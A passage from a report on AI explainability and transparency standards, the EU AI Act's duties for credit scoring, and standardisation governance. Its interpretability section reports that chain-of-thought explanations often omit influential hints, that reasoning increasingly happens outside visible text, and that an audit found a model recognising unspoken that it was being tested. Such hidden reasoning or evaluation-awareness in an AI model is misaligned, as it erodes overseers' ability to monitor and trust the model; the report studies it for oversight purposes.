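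A more basic objection is that a chain of thought can leave something out and still be accurate about the rest. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. They reproduced the usual result in three small models, where the hint test classed at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the same chains. In one, they replaced the whole chain with three dots and checked whether the answer changed, which would mean that the chain had helped produce it. For some models, an alternative test classed as faithful more than half of the chains that the hint test had classed as unfaithful.

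They also sampled the models repeatedly. With the professor hint, one model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. More attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or visual marks. The repeated sampling supports their point about incompleteness, but it does little to help a user who sees one chain of thought and cannot tell whether it is the one that mentions the hint.

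The draft of TS 6254 can express this distinction too. A rationale for a single decision need only identify "one or more causes" that affected it. A chain of thought that omits the hint but names another real cause would still be a rationale, though an incomplete one. SC 42 lists completeness separately, as one of the properties of explanation needs.

### Internal mechanisms

Interpretability research has changed direction since these experiments. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could address directly, with empirical measures of progress. Anthropic's team later made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks and now concentrates on work likely to help AI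 safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that he expects a model's outputs and written reasoning to become less useful for catching problems, because more of the processing happens without appearing in the text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

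Researchers are therefore trying to translate internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe a target model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model recognised, but did not say, that it was being tested. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. Lindsey argues that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that monitor internal activity directly.

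No public heading in TS 6254 names this kind of work. The closest is "ablation", since researchers also remove or suppress internal components to test their role, but the heading does not show whether SC 42 had that use in mind. The draft's list of abbreviations includes convolutional neural networks, which are often used for images, but not large language models. Its definitions are still broad enough to cover this work, since a "cause" can be the presence or absence of a step in the decision process. That would include the path that computed the last digit of 95.

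The omission, if it is one, currently matters little to most users of the specification. A lender that buys access to a commercial model, for example, usually cannot inspect the model's internals and needs methods it can apply to thousands of decisions. The developers of large models, who have their own research teams, are best placed to use methods that examine a model's internals.

### The case for and against a threshold

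The public parts of TS 6254 set no minimum level of faithfulness. An organisation could measure behavioural accuracy, but the definition of that term includes no minimum, and behavioural accuracy is different from faithfulness. Criteria would most naturally appear in the clause on evaluating the explainability component, but only its heading is public.

There are good reasons not to set a numerical threshold yet. If SC 42 had required reasoning models to acknowledge at least 70% of influential hints, Qwen3.5-27B would have failed with one of Young's classifiers and passed easily with the other, and DeepSeek-R1 would have failed on the figure from Chen and colleagues but passed on Young's. A supplier could therefore choose the test that suited its product. Zaman and Srivastava also warn that developers might train models to mention hints without making the rest of the reasoning more faithful.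 A threshold for chains of thought would also be of no use for a credit-scoring model that produces only a number.

The lack of an agreed minimum disadvantages the people who receive the explanations. As far as the public text shows, a lender could follow the guidance, give every refused applicant a clear and true justification, and never establish why its system refused them. The draft's definitions at least give a customer or auditor the terms to ask whether an explanation is a rationale or a justification, how the supplier tested it, and what rate it achieved with which classifier. A supplier can answer those questions without an agreed minimum, and the customer or auditor could use the answers to tell whether two suppliers' figures are comparable.

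## The transparency taxonomy ISO/IEC 12792 and legal transparency duties, 2025 to 2026

People may want more information about an AI system than an explanation of one decision provides. A lender choosing a credit-scoring system, for example, also needs its error rates, the origin of its training data and the uses for which the supplier considers it unsuitable. ISO/IEC 12792 lists such items by category and describes what each one means and why it matters to different stakeholders. SC 42 calls these items "information elements".

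According to its introduction, ISO/IEC 12792 is meant to give suppliers, customers, users and regulators common terms, describe the relevance and limits of each element of the taxonomy, and serve as a basis for narrower standards on particular technologies, industries or regions. The last purpose already matters in Europe, where a committee is writing its own transparency standard to support the EU's AI Act.

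### The four levels

Suppose a supplier sells a lender a system that scores applications for personal loans. The product includes a chat assistant, built on another company's language model, that helps applicants fill in the form. SC 42 sorts the information about such a product into four levels. Only the headings of most elements are public, so the details of this example are invented.

The context level covers society and the environment, with headings that include labour practices, consumer needs and environmental disclosures. SC 42 defines several environmental measures, such as power usage effectiveness, which is the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. If the supplier's data centre uses 12 megawatt-hours and its computers use 10 of them, the ratio is 1.2. The ratio measures the building's efficiency, so a model that needs twice as much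 computing could have the same ratio.

At the system level, the supplier would describe the product as the lender uses it, including its intended purposes, capabilities and limitations, and its recommended and precluded uses. The supplier might preclude mortgages because it trained the model only on unsecured loans. Other headings cover logging, testing, measurements during operation and access to internal elements, such as source code.

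The model level concerns the internal workings. ISO/IEC 12792 lists the procedure for building the model, its hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training), the computing hardware and cost, and its dependence on other models. It also includes a heading for "evolutive systems", whose behaviour can change without an explicit action from the developer. The chat assistant would be one if it stored earlier conversations and used them in its replies, even if nobody retrained its model.

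Datasets have their own level because several systems can use the same dataset. The headings include provenance, biases and limitations, preparation and maintenance. One limitation of the lender's data would be that it shows repayments only for people who received a loan. Nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid, so a model trained on this data may misjudge people like them.

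The levels also let companies combine their documentation. In SC 42's example, the developer of an open-source general-purpose model documents it at the model and system levels. A company that builds the model into a product can refer to the model-level part and write a new system-level description for the whole product. It can leave out the developer's recommended uses where they are irrelevant to that product. The supplier of the credit-scoring system could do this for its chat assistant if the language model's developer had published model-level documentation.

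### Constraints on disclosure

The contents list of the draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2024), had no clause on constraints, but the published standard has one. Its examples are a useful guide to the clauses that are not public. An organisation may be unable to name a dataset's funder because volunteers created the dataset or a contract forbids disclosure. Revealing data labellers' pay could infringe their privacy. A new type of system may have no alternative to compare it with.

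These exceptions are reasonable, but the last part of the clause is much wider. It lets an organisation weigh the costs and benefits of each element and define the level of transparency it needs. SC 42 mentions possible harm to individuals and society as one consideration, but does not limit whose costs count. The supplier could therefore decide not to disclose that its model is less accurate for young applicants, on the grounds that disclosure would reduce its sales. ISO/IEC 5338 requires an organisation to justify each process it omits, but the public text of ISO/IEC 12792 contains no similar rule for omitted elements.

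That text also does not oblige a provider to disclose any element. SC 42 writes that all four parts of the taxonomy "can be considered", and that their elements "do not necessarily apply to all use cases and systems". The unpublished clauses could contain individual requirements, but the clause on constraints applies to all four levels. The lender could still write the elements it wants, including accuracy by age group, into its contract.

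### From European Standard to harmonised standard

SC 42 developed the taxonomy with JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. They worked under the Vienna Agreement, which lets ISO and CEN develop a text together and vote on it in parallel. CEN approved the taxonomy on 29 August 2025 and published it unchanged that November as EN ISO/IEC 12792. The standards bodies of 34 countries then had until May 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting national standards.

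Those countries include Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, which are outside the EU. Adoption as a European Standard is therefore an arrangement between standards bodies and does not by itself give the text any effect under the AI Act.

A harmonised standard has a different legal status. The Commission requests it to support a particular EU law, and a European standards body writes it. The Commission then assesses the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From that point, a high-risk system that follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity. In a draft request, the Commission summarised Article 40 of the Act as limiting this presumption to the Act's requirements that the standard covers.

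The presumption is valuable because a company that follows the standard does not have to devise its own way of proving compliance. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance. The standards remain voluntary, and a supplier can prove compliance in another way.

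EN ISO/IEC 12792 does not confer this presumption because the Commission has not cited it for the Act. Its catalogue entry does not mention the Act, but the entry for a joint draft on logging, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), does. The taxonomy would also be a poor candidate for citation. In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman that one criterion in its checklist for assessing standards is that the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices. The taxonomy's clause on constraints leaves a great deal of choice to the organisation.

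### The AI Act's duties for a credit-scoring system

The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It exempts those that detect financial fraud, such as the bank's fictional detector. Under the Act, the supplier is the "provider" of the credit-scoring system and the lender is the "deployer". The table compares the duties of the provider, the deployer and the language model's developer with the taxonomy's public headings. "Named only" marks information that the law requires but the taxonomy only lists.

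| Provision | Duty in the example | Nearest headings in ISO/IEC 12792 | Where the law goes further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | The supplier writes technical documentation for the authorities before sale and keeps it up to date | Procedure for building the model; data provenance; verification and validation | **Named only:** training data, design choices and test results. The test reports must be dated and signed |
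| Article 13 | The supplier gives the lender instructions for use | Intended purposes; functional limitations; human factors; logging and storing | **Named only:** limitations and expected accuracy, including accuracy for particular groups where appropriate |
| Article 50 | The supplier designs the chat assistant so that applicants know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | Consumer needs | **No public heading** for such a notice |
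| Article 53 | The language model's developer documents the model for the authorities and the supplier, and publishes a summary of its training content | Dependence on other models; data used; data provenance | **Named only:** training data. **No public heading** for the copyright policy that the developer also needs |
| Article 86 | The lender explains to a refused applicant, on request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Consumer needs | **No public heading** for the explanation of an individual decision |

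The taxonomy is most useful for Articles 11 and 13, where the supplier has to describe a system, a model and its data. The supplier could use the taxonomy's headings as a checklist, but would need to check the Act to see which items are mandatory. The headings are little help with Article 86, because a person who requests an explanation under it wants to know about one decision. TS 6254 is closer to meeting that need.

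### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

Applicants already have a related right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The EU Court of Justice interpreted that right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her.

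The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be. That test would have shown that the refusal letter in the earlier example of the two lending rules was misleading, since a higher income alone would not have changed the decision. The words "actually applied" suggest that the Court had in mind what TS 6254 calls a rationale, rather than just any sufficient justification.

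Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then balances the interests and decides what the person may see. Under the taxonomy's clause on constraints, the organisation weighs the interests itself. A supplier that withheld information in line with ISO/IEC 12792 could still have to hand it over under the GDPR.

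The GDPR right applies to automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output, but only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Article 86 would therefore matter most to an applicant whose case a loan officer had genuinely reconsidered.

### The position in December 2026

Some of the Act's duties do not apply yet. Article 53 has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation postponed the high-risk duties but did not change the date of Article 50. The high-risk duties will apply to credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as machinery from August 2028. The supplier therefore has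 another year before it must comply with Articles 11 and 13. Refused applicants probably cannot rely on Article 86 before then either, because it applies only to high-risk systems.

So far the Commission has cited one harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard concerns the supplier's internal procedures, so following it does not create a presumption that the instructions for the lender satisfy Article 13.

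JTC 21 is preparing a separate standard, prEN 18229, for logging, transparency and human oversight. It originally planned to cover all three in one part. In March 2026, the Serbian standards body ISS (2026) still listed transparency and human oversight together as Part 3, but each subject now has its own part:

- **Part 1, logging:** CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* went to public enquiry on 28 May 2026.
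- **Part 2, transparency:** the CEN-CENELEC abstract describes a document with requirements as well as terminology and guidance. A list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité has it as still under development.
- **Part 3, human oversight:** the public enquiry in Germany ran until 7 October 2026, according to the country's standards body, DIN (2026).

Only Part 2 could eventually give the supplier a presumption of conformity with Article 13. It is unlikely to do the same for the other transparency duties, because the Commission's request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43. For parts of Article 50, the Commission has turned to a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes.

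To save time, CEN and CENELEC allow JTC 21 to skip the final vote on a standard if the enquiry result is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure. JTC 21 then cannot address comments from the enquiry until the next version, so a first edition may contain faults that readers have already pointed out.

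### Why JTC 21 is writing its own standards

JTC 21 declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC's SC 42, chiefly because the international documents did not fit the Act. The mismatch is clearest in the definition of risk. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If a scoring model wrongly refused 1,000 creditworthy applicants, a lender using ISO's definition might count a small loss of business, but the Act would require the model's supplier to consider how the refusals harmed the applicants.

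The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's management system standard, as a basis for Article 17 for similar reasons, citing "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system. In a 2024 brief on harmonised standards for the Act, the Commission's Joint Research Centre argued more broadly that existing international standards focus on organisations and their goals. The Act needs standards that address risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, apply to the AI system itself, and set requirements clear enough to check. On the public evidence, ISO/IEC 12792 applies to the AI system itself, but its requirements are not clear enough to check.

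There is still a good case for reusing international standards. A supplier that sells in several regions can document its system once under common headings, then add what each law requires. World Trade Organization rules also favour international standards as a basis for regulation, except where they would be ineffective or inappropriate. SC 42's taxonomy was available two years before the high-risk duties for credit scoring begin, but the European transparency standard is unfinished.

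Logging shows how international and European standards can be combined. SC 42 and JTC 21 are processing ISO/IEC 24970, which sets out common capabilities and an information model for logs, in parallel. JTC 21 is also writing prEN 18229-1. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes how the two standards divide the work of supporting Article 12, the Act's rule on logging. A similar arrangement would suit transparency. ISO/IEC 12792 could supply the terms, and prEN 18229-2 could specify which elements a provider must disclose, to whom and in how much detail.

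### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The transparency of JTC 21's own decision-making is also disputed. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated the committee. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the minutes and working documents to the public.

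The Commission replied that it did not hold the affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about one another's identity or affiliation. The Commission also cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The questionnaire is weak evidence against the complaint, because an independent expert may be a consultant with undisclosed clients, which was one of the group's concerns.

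The two sides also disagreed about what the law requires. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission's view is that this interest applies only after a standard has been cited in the Official Journal, so it does not cover drafts and minutes. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in an April 2026 letter that the Court had not decided whether the same interest could apply to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

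Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open. Her office publicised that request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding. For now, outsiders can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but they cannot readily find out who its drafters work for or why the committee rejected an alternative.
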